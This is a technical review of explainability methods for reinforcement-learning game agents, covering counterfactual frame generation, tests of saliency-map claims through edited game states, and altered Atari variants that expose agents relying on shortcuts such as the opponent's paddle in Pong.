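The first term keeps w close to w₀, and the second falls as the probability of the counterfactual action a′ rises. Suppose a′ has a probability of 0.1 at the starting point, so the total there is ln 0.9, or −0.11. A point at a squared distance of 0.2 with a probability of 0.6 gives 0.2 + ln 0.4, or −0.72. A point at a squared distance of 1.5 with a probability of 0.8 gives −0.11 again, so the second point is the best of the three because it has the lowest total. The generator then produces the altered frame from the original 16 numbers and the action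 probabilities at the new point.

The search uses gradient descent on w to find an intervention. The gradients pass through the agent's last layer and the autoencoder but never reach the pixels. The search makes a′ more probable at w, but it does not check what the agent does when it sees the finished picture.

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) made this check on five agents, including the two that Olson and colleagues had trained for Space Invaders. The agents chose the intended action on only 17 to 28 per cent of the altered frames. The true figure may differ somewhat, because the method generates one frame and the agents need four, so Huber and colleagues fed each agent four copies of the same frame, which show no movement. Even so, the result is a serious problem for an explanation that claims the agent would have acted differently in the state shown.

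### Finding the agent that cannot see its ship

Olson and colleagues first tested whether the frames looked real. Thirty people who were not machine learning experts rated 30 Space Invaders images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames scored 4.97 on average, the method's frames 4.00, and frames from a simplified version of the method 1.93. The difference between the real frames and the method's frames was not significant, but the study was small and the gap was almost one point, so this result does not show that they looked equally real.

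The second study tested whether the frames help people find a fault. The researchers trained two Space Invaders agents, one normal and one that could not see its own ship. The two scored about equally, and people could not tell them apart by watching them play. Sixty participants watched a video of each agent and guessed which was faulty. They then studied ten explanations for each agent and guessed again. Each explanation showed the original frame, the altered frame and a picture highlighting the differences.

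Half of the participants saw generated frames. The number who identified the faulty agent rose from 17 of 30 to 27 of 30, and 60 per cent also worked out what it couldn't see, which none had done from the videos. The other half saw real frames, chosen from 25 million stored ones as the closest in which the agent had acted differently. Their correct answers fell from 19 to 14, although the fall was not statistically significant. The stored frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, for example by having many more or fewer enemies.

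The generated frames helped people find the fault because they never changed the position of the faulty agent's ship. Yet most of the frames failed as counterfactual states. When Huber and colleagues tested these two agents, only 17 and 18 per cent of the frames produced the intended action. Huber and colleagues suggest that the method is good at leaving irrelevant objects unchanged, which is enough to reveal an object the agent can't see. The fault shows only in a pattern across many frames.

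### Translating a frame from one action to another

GANterfactual-RL treats the problem as image translation, like turning a picture of a horse into one of a zebra without changing the background. It sorts recorded frames by the action the agent chose in each. A generator G then learns to turn a frame s from one group into a frame G(s, a′) that looks like it belongs in the group for action a′.

A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real frames from generated ones and to predict the agent's action from a frame. Training rewards the generator when its frame passes as real and when the discriminator predicts a′. A further term requires that translating the frame back gives the original:

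‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁

This term is meant to keep irrelevant features unchanged, but it does not directly limit the size of the change. For example, the term is zero if the generator moves a ghost across the screen and the return translation moves it back.

The generator and discriminator are trained with gradients, but the method never differentiates the agent. It needs only a record of the action the agent chose in each frame, so it can explain any policy. Once trained, the generator produces an altered frame in one forward pass, without a separate search.

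The agents chose the intended action on 46 to 70 per cent of the frames. This is much better than the earlier method, but many frames still fail, probably because the generator is trained against the discriminator's imitation of the agent rather than the agent itself. Huber and colleagues also removed duplicate training frames and balanced the number of frames per action. Without these steps, the success rate for one Ms. Pac-Man agent fell from 59 to 45 per cent.

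Their user study used three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. The first earned the normal game score, which favours eating blue ghosts. The second earned points only for power pills, and the third earned a point for every step it survived. Participants saw five frames per agent and chose the objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They could score up to 3 points across the three agents.

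| Participants saw | Number | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original frames only | 30 | 0.80 |
| Frames from the method of Olson and colleagues as well | 28 | 1.18 |
| Frames from GANterfactual-RL as well | 23 | 1.65 |

GANterfactual-RL did significantly better than both alternatives. However, the researchers recruited 30 people per group and then excluded some, including anyone who never looked at the altered frames. One group saw no altered frames, so this rule may have removed careless participants from only the other two.

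A better understanding of the strategies did not help participants choose an agent for scoring points or for surviving. The three groups did about equally well at both choices. Participants who saw altered frames were no more satisfied than those who saw none, and some complained about visual errors.

Huber and colleagues also compare their result with an earlier study of saliency maps on a similar task. In that study, adding saliency maps to selected frames gave no benefit, and participants earned 37 per cent of the possible points. This suggests that altered frames may be easier to use than heat maps, but no experiment here tested both.

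### Whether the agent could get there

Two states can have almost identical features even when it takes the agent many steps to get from one to the other. If a wall separates two neighbouring squares, moving the agent between them changes one coordinate by 1, but walking around the wall might take 12 steps. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this makes distance between features a poor criterion for reinforcement learning. They want the measure to include time, and explanations to respect features that the rules of the environment fix, such as the position of a goal. Ideally, an explanation would also list the actions that lead to the altered state. In the strategy game StarCraft, for example, a player who asks why the agent didn't attack could learn that it would first have to build an army.

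They also point out that an agent's action may depend on more than the visible state. A self-driving taxi might take a detour because it is going to collect a second passenger. The relevant counterfactual is then a different goal, which can't be represented by changing the road.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, turn part of this argument into a method. RACCER searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the actual state to one where the agent chooses a′. It scores each sequence on three measures, all of which should be low:

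- The number of actions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- One minus the probability that the agent itself would take these actions. The paper calls this fidelity, but it measures how typical the route is of the agent, and says nothing about how the network uses its inputs.
- One minus the probability that the agent chooses a′ at the end, estimated by running the sequence several times in a simulator with chance events.

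Suppose one route has two actions, which the agent would take with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the agent then chooses a′ in nine of ten runs. If we divide the number of actions by a maximum of 20, the three scores are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8 with equal weights. Another route has five actions with a probability of 0.95 each, after which the agent always chooses a′. Its scores are 0.25, 0.23 and 0, which add up to 0.48. RACCER selects the longer route, which has the lower total because the agent is more likely to take it.

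RACCER builds a tree of possible futures in the simulator and uses no gradients. Gajcin and Dusparic compared it with GANterfactual-RL in two small grid games. In one, an agent must shoot a dragon while trees grow back and block its line of fire. RACCER found a counterfactual state in 75 per cent of cases in this game and 81 per cent in the other, and the agent chose the intended action in every state it found. GANterfactual-RL always produced a state, but the agent chose the intended action in only 58 and 46 per cent of those states, respectively. In most cases where RACCER found nothing, a well-trained agent would never have taken the requested action.

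RACCER also did far better on its own three measures, as expected, because it optimises them. The comparison also disadvantages GANterfactual-RL, which Huber and colleagues designed for images.

In a user study with 121 people, those who saw RACCER's states predicted the agent's next action correctly 76 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for GANterfactual-RL, a significant difference. But RACCER did not help people choose between an agent that kept its costs low and one that finished quickly regardless of cost. Every group received explanations, so the study cannot show how much either method helps. *ACTER* (2024) tested explanations that show how different earlier actions would have avoided a car crash, and found that they did not help non-experts diagnose and correct failures.

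*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) tests the methods on a simulated bike-sharing scheme whose state has 38 features. The researchers adapted GANterfactual-RL to this kind of data. After many hours of training, it produced each state in less than a millisecond, but 18 per cent of its states broke basic constraints, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. Three versions of RACCER broke none of these constraints but took between 35 and 191 seconds per state. One version, RACCER-Rewind, changes the agent's past actions to find out what would have had to happen earlier. The researchers did not test whether the explanations helped users.

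### Steering the agent somewhere unfamiliar

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, also require states to be reachable, but do not search for a particular action. They want to show people how an agent behaves in situations it rarely meets in training, so they let the agent play, pause it at a random moment, and hand control to a second policy that explores. After a fixed number of steps, the original agent takes over from the state the explorer reached, and people watch a video of what it does.

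They tested this in a grid of four connected rooms, with an agent that did well when it started in the room where it had trained and usually failed when it started in another. One group of participants saw randomly chosen videos of the agent starting in its usual room. A second group saw videos from the same room that included the moments when the agent was most certain of its action. A third group saw videos that began where the explorer had left the agent.

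In the first task, participants saw the agent in the unfamiliar room and had to pick its real behaviour from three videos. They were right 4 per cent of the time after random videos, 15 per cent after videos of certain moments and 36 per cent after the exploration videos, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The exploration videos therefore did not teach people to recognise the agent's behaviour, but they did not mislead them either. One of the wrong options always showed an agent that succeeded, and people who had seen only successes may have picked it for that reason. Each group had only ten members.

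In the second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given state. Those who watched the exploration videos were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 63 and 64 per cent in the other groups, but the difference was not significant. Frost and colleagues programmed the explorer by hand to reach every part of the grid evenly, which would be much harder in a complex environment.

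### When several things change at once

A counterfactual state shows that some set of changes alters the action, but it doesn't show which of them was responsible. In an example that Olson and colleagues used to train their participants, the agent shoots in the original frame and would move right in the altered one. The altered frame differs in two ways: the ship is under a barrier, and the damaged barrier is whole again. If the agent really does move right on the altered frame, at least three rules fit both frames:

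| Ship moved | Barrier repaired | Only the ship matters | Both changes needed | Either change enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Shoot | Shoot | Shoot |
| Yes | No | Right | Shoot | Right |
| No | Yes | Shoot | Shoot | Right |
| Yes | Yes | Right | Right | Right |

The explanation shows only the top and bottom rows, where the rules agree. To tell the rules apart, one has to make the two changes separately and run the agent on each frame.

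A perfect search would rule out some of these possibilities. If s′ is the nearest realistic state in which the agent chooses a′, then undoing any one of its changes must either make the agent choose an action other than a′ or produce an unrealistic state. Otherwise, the state with one fewer change would be nearer, and the search would have found it. In the table, this leaves only the rule that needs both changes, as long as the two frames in the middle rows are realistic and closer to the original.

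Neither generator guarantees such a minimum. Olson and colleagues measure distance in the agent's compressed activity, where a small step can change several objects in the picture. For the Ms. Pac-Man agent rewarded for survival, GANterfactual-RL changed 55 per cent of the pixel values on average, although most of the changes must have been tiny. Both generators also learn from recorded play which pictures go with which actions. If a barrier is usually intact when the agent moves right, the generator may repair it in a picture meant to make the agent move right, even if the agent ignores barriers.

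One can remove unnecessary changes after finding a counterfactual state. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* describes growing spheres, a method for ordinary classifiers that resets the altered features one by one, starting with those that changed least. A similar procedure for games would have to reset whole objects, because a partly restored object, such as a ghost, is no more realistic than a blurred one.

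This is harder for states that the agent reaches by playing. In the bike-sharing test, the states found by RACCER differed from the original in 31 to 59 per cent of their features, or roughly 12 to 23 of the 38. The agent is responding to the combined result of everything that happened along the way, and the experimenter often cannot undo one change alone without breaking the rules that made the state realistic. If a van has moved five bikes from one station to another, restoring the number at only the first station adds five bikes that do not exist.

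## Testing saliency maps by changing the game state

When an experimenter moves an object by editing the simulator's variables, the game redraws the whole picture, so the frame has no blurred patches or holes. Atrey and colleagues used such edits to test what people conclude from saliency maps. A map shows which parts of one frame affect the network's output, but people often infer much more. For example, they may conclude that a Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the gaps in the wall that let the ball through to the top. If that conclusion is right, the agent should respond to a tunnel wherever it is, which an experimenter can check by moving the tunnel.

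### What researchers had concluded from saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues first surveyed how researchers used saliency maps. They searched 90 papers that cited the original work on four kinds of map: Jacobian maps, perturbation maps made by blurring, object maps, and maps from a network's attention layers, which learn to give some regions of the input more weight than others. They found 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, containing 46 claims in total.

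| Number of claims | Jacobian maps | Perturbation maps | Object maps | Attention maps | All maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made in the papers | 21 | 11 | 5 | 9 | 46 |
| Explaining the agent's behaviour | 19 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| Backed by a further experiment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

All 46 claims equated the bright regions with what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. In one, researchers concluded that their agent, which played the driving game Enduro, recognised dawn from the colours of the sky and mountains and was preparing for a new race.

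Only 3 of the 46 claims (7 per cent) had support from a further experiment. This percentage depends heavily on one paper, by Yang and colleagues, which made 17 of the claims and tested none of them. Still, only 2 of the 11 papers tested any of their claims. The survey counts tests of claims about agents, so it leaves out tests of a saliency method itself, such as the hint-pixel experiment of Greydanus and colleagues.

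Two of the three tested claims come from Annasamy and Sycara. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet beside its usual route, and the agent passed without eating it. When they turned a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear the ships. The third claim was that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. Rupprecht and colleagues watched it play several more games and found that it usually suffocated.

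Atrey and colleagues also complain that some claims are unfalsifiable. Their example is the claim that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, which they doubt any experiment could refute. But if the agent takes divers for enemies, replacing a diver with an enemy in the same place should have little effect on its actions, and an experiment could test that.

### Which changes preserve a concept

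Atrey and colleagues group interventions into three classes by what they change. The last column of the table refers to the concept in the claim being tested, such as "tunnel" or "nearby enemy".

| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distortion | Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Unchanged |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed |

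Blurring a patch is a distortion, and most saliency methods work this way. Mirroring the board in Breakout is usually semantics-preserving, because it moves everything but leaves the same objects in the same arrangement. A "fat-hand" intervention, a term from research on causal models, is meant to change one thing but unintentionally changes others. Atrey and colleagues give the example of moving the player to a new position.

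The same edit can belong to different classes depending on the claim. Suppose the ball is below column 13 of the wall and a tunnel is in column 15. Shifting the wall four columns to the left moves the tunnel to column 11. This preserves the concept "tunnel" but not the concept "tunnel to the right of the ball". If the agent then behaves differently, it may be responding sensibly to the new arrangement.

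### Writing a claim that an experiment can refute

To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues propose a template:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ agent has learned {representation R} resulting in {behaviour B}

For the tunnel, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly complete tunnel, and B is moving the paddle so that the ball flies towards it. The template requires researchers to name a behaviour, whereas "the agent focuses on the tunnel" predicts no particular behaviour. The arrow marks a hypothesis rather than a logical deduction, because bright bricks in the saliency map are compatible with many other explanations. The hypothesis would fail if the agent had not learned R, or if R did not produce B.

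The test changes the game state while preserving the concepts in X, then computes a new map. An object's saliency is the average saliency in a box drawn around it. If the objects have similar saliency after the change, the result supports the claim.

The procedure assumes that if an agent has learned a concept, its saliency patterns will be similar wherever the concept applies. Atrey and colleagues justify this by pointing out that what the agent has learned stays fixed during the test. But fixed weights guarantee only that the same input gives the same output, so the network could still treat two tunnels differently.

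### Editing a game in Toybox

Most researchers run Atari games in the Arcade Learning Environment, which emulates the original console. It provides an image of the screen or the 1,024 bits of the console's memory, but no labelled list of bricks, enemies and positions. *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) therefore rewrites the games so that experimenters can read and edit these variables directly. It includes Breakout, Space Invaders and Amidar, a maze game in which the player earns points by covering every stretch of track while avoiding enemies.

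An experimenter can pause a Toybox game at any moment, export its state, change a variable and resume. If they remove a brick, the game draws the next frame with a gap, and the ball can fly through it. If they only painted over the brick in the image, the network's input would still show a gap, but the ball would bounce off the brick.

The games in *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) closely imitate the Atari originals but are not exact copies. Tosch, Clary and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms on both versions. The agents did about equally well on both versions of Breakout and Amidar. The Space Invaders scores were not comparable because Toybox included only the first level of that game.

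Also, editing a variable has a lasting effect only if the game's rules use the new value. Amidar's enemies follow a fixed timetable, so if an experimenter moves one, it jumps back to its scheduled position at the next step. To make the change last, Tosch and colleagues had to replace the timetable with rules that choose an enemy's next move from its current position.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

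Atrey and colleagues used A2C to train an agent for each game. In Breakout, they started from a frame in which the tunnel was bright on the saliency map and the paddle was on the right. They moved the wall sideways by different amounts. The tunnel became less salient when they moved the wall left and more salient when they moved it right.

This could be a fat-hand effect, since moving the wall also changes where the tunnel is relative to the ball and paddle. So they also moved the ball and paddle to the left, and in another version mirrored all three. The tunnel still did not have the saliency it had in the original frame. They conclude that neither the presence of the tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle caused the original saliency.

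That conclusion is too strong, because the tunnel may matter only in certain places. Suppose an agent's logit for moving right is 2 if there is a gap in column 15 and 0 otherwise. If the tunnel is in column 15, filling it in lowers the logit by 2, so its score, half the squared change, is ½ × 2² = 2. If the tunnel is in column 4, filling it in changes nothing, so its score is 0. The tunnel caused the high score in the first frame, even though a tunnel elsewhere has no effect.

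Both scores in this example are accurate. The gap in column 15 did influence this move, even though the agent has not learned to aim at tunnels in general. The type of network that Atrey and colleagues used could easily learn a rule tied to one position. Its first layers apply the same filters across the whole screen, but a later layer has separate weights for each position, so the network can learn to respond to a gap on the right without learning to respond to one on the left.

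Finding out whether an agent aims at tunnels requires seeing where it hits the ball, which the saliency test did not measure. Foley and colleagues tested this on two agents trained with PPO. For each brick in the wall, they removed all the others in its column, so that hitting the last one would complete a tunnel. They gave the agents 30 trials on each board. The median time to remove the last brick ranged from 17 to 400 steps.

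The agent trained for 10 million steps usually hit the ball to the right side of the screen, and the one trained for 50 million usually hit it to the centre column. Both did this whatever the board looked like. These were not the agents in the saliency test, but they show that a Breakout agent can become good at using one tunnel without learning to use tunnels in general. For such an agent, an accurate saliency map should change when the tunnel moves.

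Combining the two measurements would separate several possibilities:

| After the tunnel moves | Agent aims at the new tunnel | Agent does not aim at it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tunnel is bright | Supports the claim | The tunnel may affect the outputs without changing the move |
| Tunnel is dark | The map may miss an influence, or the agent may hit there by habit | The map may be accurate, and the claim is false |

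The test by Atrey and colleagues shows that high saliency on one tunnel does not imply similar saliency on every tunnel, but it does not show that the saliency map of the original frame is wrong.

Agents can fail to generalise in Amidar too. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) filled in a single stretch of track before the game began. The agent had less to do, but its reward fell to about a tenth. They also compared the activity of the network's last layer on edited states with its activity on training states. Among several kinds of edit, the agent did worst after those that produced activity least like that seen in training. A frame can therefore be drawn correctly and look ordinary to a person, yet be an unrealistic input because the agent could never reach it by playing.

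### Changing the score shown in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. This is possible because the game is deterministic. If the agent always follows the same path, its score reaches 40 at about the same point each time, so it could learn to turn left at 40 and right at 120.

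They tested this by changing the score in four ways:

- Reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- Replace it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- Fix it for the whole game at a value from 0 to 200.
- Start it at 3,000 and lower it by 1 to 20 at every step.

They averaged the results of 50 runs over the first 1,000 steps. All four changes altered how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. The resets and random numbers clearly made it play worse. Yet the score's saliency over time was nearly the same as in an unaltered game.

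Changing the score in Amidar led the agent to different results, so the maps were partly right about the score: it influences how this agent plays. In Ms. Pac-Man, the score may be bright only because it helps the agent estimate a state's value, but that cannot be the whole explanation in Amidar.

The maps did not show how the agent would respond to a different score. Suppose the Q-values for left and right are 6 and 5 when the score is 40, and 5 and 6 when it is 120. If the digits are painted over, both Q-values are 5. The agent turns left in the first case and right in the second, but the object saliency of the score is 6 − 5 = 1 both times. Atrey and colleagues likewise write that saliency underdetermines behaviour. Object saliency compares the actual score with a blank patch, while their experiment compares it with another score.

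They also tested whether larger changes in reward went with larger changes in saliency. The table gives the correlations for object maps and, for each, the probability (p) of a correlation at least that strong if the two changes were unrelated.

| Change to the score | Correlation | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reset to 0 | 0.274 | about 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Random number | 0.142 | 0.000007 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | 0.20 |
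| Counting down | 0.119 | 0.00015 |

In the paper's table, all but one of these correlations are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, although the text describes all but one as insignificant. They are still weak. The square of the largest is 0.075, so a straight line accounts for only 7.5 per cent of the variation.

The p-values are also too small. They match a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent observations, but an agent's total reward barely changes from one step to the next. Early deaths can also add to the correlation, because Atrey and colleagues set the saliency to zero for the rest of a run once the agent had died. If the score's saliency is 5 in every surviving run and 10 of the 50 agents have died, the average falls to 4. Dead agents also stop earning reward, so the two averages fall together.

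Among the other saliency methods, blur maps gave correlations from −0.10 to −0.02, and three of the correlations for Jacobian maps were between 0.26 and 0.29. So a change in the score's saliency was at best a poor guide to how much the altered score affected the agent's reward.

### Moving the enemies in Amidar

In the third test, Atrey and colleagues examined their impression that enemies became brighter as they approached the player. They hypothesized that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoided them. They recorded 1,000 frames of one game and measured each enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, calculated as the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances. They then moved salient enemies nearer and farther by hand and measured the saliency again.

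The table shows how much saliency changed for each unit of extra distance. The hypothesis predicts negative slopes, and † marks those with a p-value below 0.05.

| Enemy | Object maps, normal play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur maps, normal play | Blur maps, enemy moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.052† | −0.374† |
| 2 | −0.001 | 0.013 | −0.043† | 0.536 |
| 3 | 0.004† | −0.008 | −0.065† | −0.039 |
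| 4 | −0.008† | −0.011 | −0.103† | −0.005 |
| 5 | 0.001 | −0.033 | −0.062† | −0.083 |

For object maps, saliency had no consistent relationship with distance, which is a more accurate description than the paper's statement that the two were clearly uncorrelated. Two enemies had significant slopes with opposite signs during normal play. Enemy 4 became brighter as it approached (correlation −0.275), and enemy 3 became dimmer (0.119). The paper also lists a correlation of −0.298 and a p-value of 0.35 for enemy 2, which cannot both be right for 1,000 frames. The decimal point is probably misplaced, since a correlation of −0.0298 would give that p-value.

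The blur maps contradict the text more clearly. All five enemies became brighter as they approached during normal play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. The Jacobian maps also had five negative slopes, four of them significant. Successive frames are not independent here either, so the p-values overstate the evidence, but the consistent direction suggests that the researchers' visual impression was right for both kinds of map.

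The impression could be right even if distance isn't the cause. The enemies follow a timetable, so an enemy may tend to be near the player when the agent is sensitive to it for another reason. Moving the enemies by hand can separate these explanations. This had no significant effect in object maps. In blur maps, enemy 1 became significantly brighter when moved closer (p = 0.01), but if distance had no effect on any enemy, at least one of five tests would still give a result this strong about 5 per cent of the time.

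The tests of the other enemies had little chance of detecting such an effect. Enemy 1 was salient more often, so the researchers could move it more often. Judging from the published correlations and p-values, they had roughly 400 observations for enemy 1 and 110 for enemy 2. With 110 observations, a correlation as strong as enemy 1's would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time. The blur-map results therefore don't settle the question.

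The results for Jacobian maps after moving the enemies cannot show whether distance had an effect. Atrey and colleagues list the slope, correlation and p-value as zero for every enemy, although a correlation of zero would have a p-value of 1. They interpret the zeros as a sign that distance had no effect, but it seems more likely that the calculation had no usable data.

Even a clear result would settle only part of the hypothesis, because the test did not measure whether the agent avoided enemies. Distance is also only a rough guide to danger in a maze, where an enemy on a neighbouring track may be close but unable to reach the player soon. An agent that has memorised a safe route may not need to watch the enemies. Tosch and colleagues suspected that their own Amidar agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies. An accurate saliency map of such an agent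 might show little connection between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player.

### Replies and later tests

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, which researchers should then test by experiment. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which counts 32 saliency-map methods, refers readers to their paper for a detailed analysis. Rosynski and colleagues view gradient maps more favourably, as a debugging tool that can reveal when an agent collects its rewards by memorising a policy instead of responding to the environment. This use fits the recommendation, since a map can raise the suspicion of memorisation and an experiment like the one with the extra pellet in Ms. Pac-Man can then test it.

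Huber and colleagues object that Atrey and colleagues relied on people inspecting maps, both to form the hypotheses and to check them. The criticism is fair for the Breakout test, which compares maps by eye. It is less fair for the Amidar tests, which measure saliency and calculate correlations, although people still chose what to test.

The insertion test that Huber and colleagues used instead checks whether a map ranks pixels by their effect on the network's output, while the tests in Toybox check whether a person's explanation still holds in a new state. A map for the agent that responds only to a gap in column 15 could do very well on the insertion test in every frame, even though the explanation "it aims at tunnels" would be wrong.

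Beylier and colleagues cite the finding that only 7 per cent of claims had experimental support, and they include tests of behaviour in their own method. In their Breakout test with recoloured bricks, saliency indicated which agents an edit would harm. This is compatible with the Amidar result because the two studies made different comparisons. Beylier and colleagues compared agents that relied on the bricks to different degrees, while Atrey and colleagues varied the score shown to a single agent.

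Beylier and colleagues also studied a simulated arm with 26 muscles that had to press whichever of four coloured buttons a display indicated. The agents controlling the arm received images and proprioception (readings of the arm's joint angles and forces). Proprioception received more relevance than the images. The buttons never moved, so the researchers suspected that the agents had learned where they were and no longer needed to see them.

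They therefore trained a second group of agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. The buttons had significantly more relevance in this group (p = 0.009), as expected if the agents now had to look for them. But the second group also scored far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4, so the difference in relevance may partly reflect how well the agents had learned the task. Because the comparison is between two sets of networks, it also cannot prove that the original agents ignored the buttons. Testing that would require moving the buttons while the original agents were playing and checking whether the agents still reached for the old positions.

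## Measuring behaviour in altered games

Atrey and colleagues edited games to test the conclusions people draw from saliency maps, but an edited game can also show, without any map, what an agent relies on. Researchers train an agent in the original game, change one element, and compare the agent's behaviour in the two versions, looking at either the actions it chooses in particular states or the return it collects over whole episodes. The agent's weights stay fixed after training, and researchers don't have to look inside the network.

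A fall in return is easy to measure but has several possible causes. The agent may have relied on the element that changed. But the altered game may also be harder, offer fewer rewards, or produce frames unlike any the agent saw in training. Separating these causes can take a lot of work, as it does in Pong.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past a computer-controlled opponent. The opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the height of its paddle indicates the height of the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. An agent could therefore play well while watching the opponent and almost ignoring the ball.

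The researchers discovered this by reading the policy of one of the agents they had built, called SCoBots. These agents turn the positions of objects into quantities such as the distance between two objects, then choose an action with a decision tree. The tree for Pong used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues then tested ordinary agents that play from pixels. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's and ranges from −21 to 21. In the original game, agents trained with PPO averaged 16.4, compared with 14.6 for the human reference and −20.7 for random play. Saliency maps marked the ball and both paddles, as one might expect for a good player. They then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The same agents could not return the ball, and their scores fell to the level of random play, as did those of the SCoBots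 that had the opponent among their inputs.

To test whether Pong can be played well without seeing the opponent, Delfosse and colleagues trained new SCoBots with the opponent removed from their inputs. These agents scored 17.5 in the original game and could also play the version with the hidden opponent. The ball and the agent's own paddle therefore provide enough information, so the first agents failed because of what they had learned.

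### Two effects of the same ball

A made-up policy shows how an agent can seem to follow the ball while hardly using it. Suppose the agent moves the centre of its paddle to the height given by

action score = 0.1 × ball height + 0.9 × opponent height

and the opponent tracks the ball exactly.

| Situation | Ball | Opponent | Action score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ball moves up 20, opponent follows | 120 | 120 | 120 |
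| Ball moves up 20, opponent frozen | 120 | 100 | 102 |
| Opponent moves up 20, ball stays | 100 | 120 | 118 |

In normal play, raising the ball by 20 pixels raises the score by 20, so the ball's total effect is 1.0 per pixel. With the opponent frozen, the score rises by only 2, so the direct effect is 0.1. The other 0.9 passes through the opponent's paddle. The agent always meets the ball in the original game, so watching it play there would never reveal the difference between the total and direct effects. The centre of the agent's paddle ends up 18 pixels from the ball when the opponent is frozen. The paddle is 16 pixels high and reaches only 8 pixels either side of its centre, so the agent misses.

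A gradient map of this policy would correctly mark both the ball and the opponent, because both derivatives are above zero. But it would also mark both for a different agent that watches the ball to reach it and the opponent to aim past it. Delfosse and colleagues note that their maps suggested this more flattering explanation. Hiding the opponent would distinguish the two agents, because the one that aims would place its shots less well but still return the ball.

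They conclude that their results cast doubt on the faithfulness and granularity of importance maps. The criticism of granularity is better supported. The maps did mark the opponent's paddle, and hiding that paddle ruined the agents' play. But the maps could not show what the agents used the paddle for, because a heat map has only one number for each place on the screen. The shortcut may not be universal, since the maps of the Pong agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied were bright mainly on the agent's own paddle.

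### Freezing the opponent instead of hiding it

One weakness of hiding the opponent is that the agents had never seen a frame without one. In the made-up policy, "opponent height" has no correct value when the opponent is missing. If the network treats it as 0, a ball at height 100 gives a score of 10, and the paddle moves far away from the ball. A network that mostly followed the ball might also fail if the empty left side of the screen disrupted its calculations. Poor play with the opponent hidden therefore doesn't show whether an agent relied on the opponent's position or mostly followed the ball.

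LazyEnemy, a Pong variant in a collection called HackAtari, changes how the opponent behaves while keeping every object on the screen and its appearance unchanged. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, built more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. Toybox rewrites games, but HackAtari edits the memory of the emulated console while the original game runs, because the original source code is proprietary. For LazyEnemy, the researchers found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is heading towards the agent, HackAtari overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. The opponent therefore stands still while the agent has to decide where to put its paddle, and moves again once the agent has returned the ball. The game should be no harder to win, since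 the opponent spends less time getting into position.

They tested six kinds of agent trained on the original game. C51, i-DQN and MDQN are variants of DQN, while IMPALA trains a policy on experience from many copies of the game at once. The scores are averages over the middle half of the episodes, which limits the influence of unusually good or bad games. The last column gives the change in score as a share of the original lead over random play, which scores −20.6 in both versions:

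change = [(altered score − random) − (original score − random)] / (original score − random)

| Player | Original Pong | Opponent frozen | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

Five of the six agents lost most of their ability to play. This is strong evidence that the opponent's movement affects what they do, and the evidence doesn't depend on a missing object. IMPALA's two scores have overlapping confidence intervals, so it may not have become worse. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its training method explains this, but they also say it has a more complex network than the others. An appendix describes their PPO agents as using the same type of network as IMPALA. If that is right, the network alone cannot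 explain the difference, because the PPO agents got much worse.

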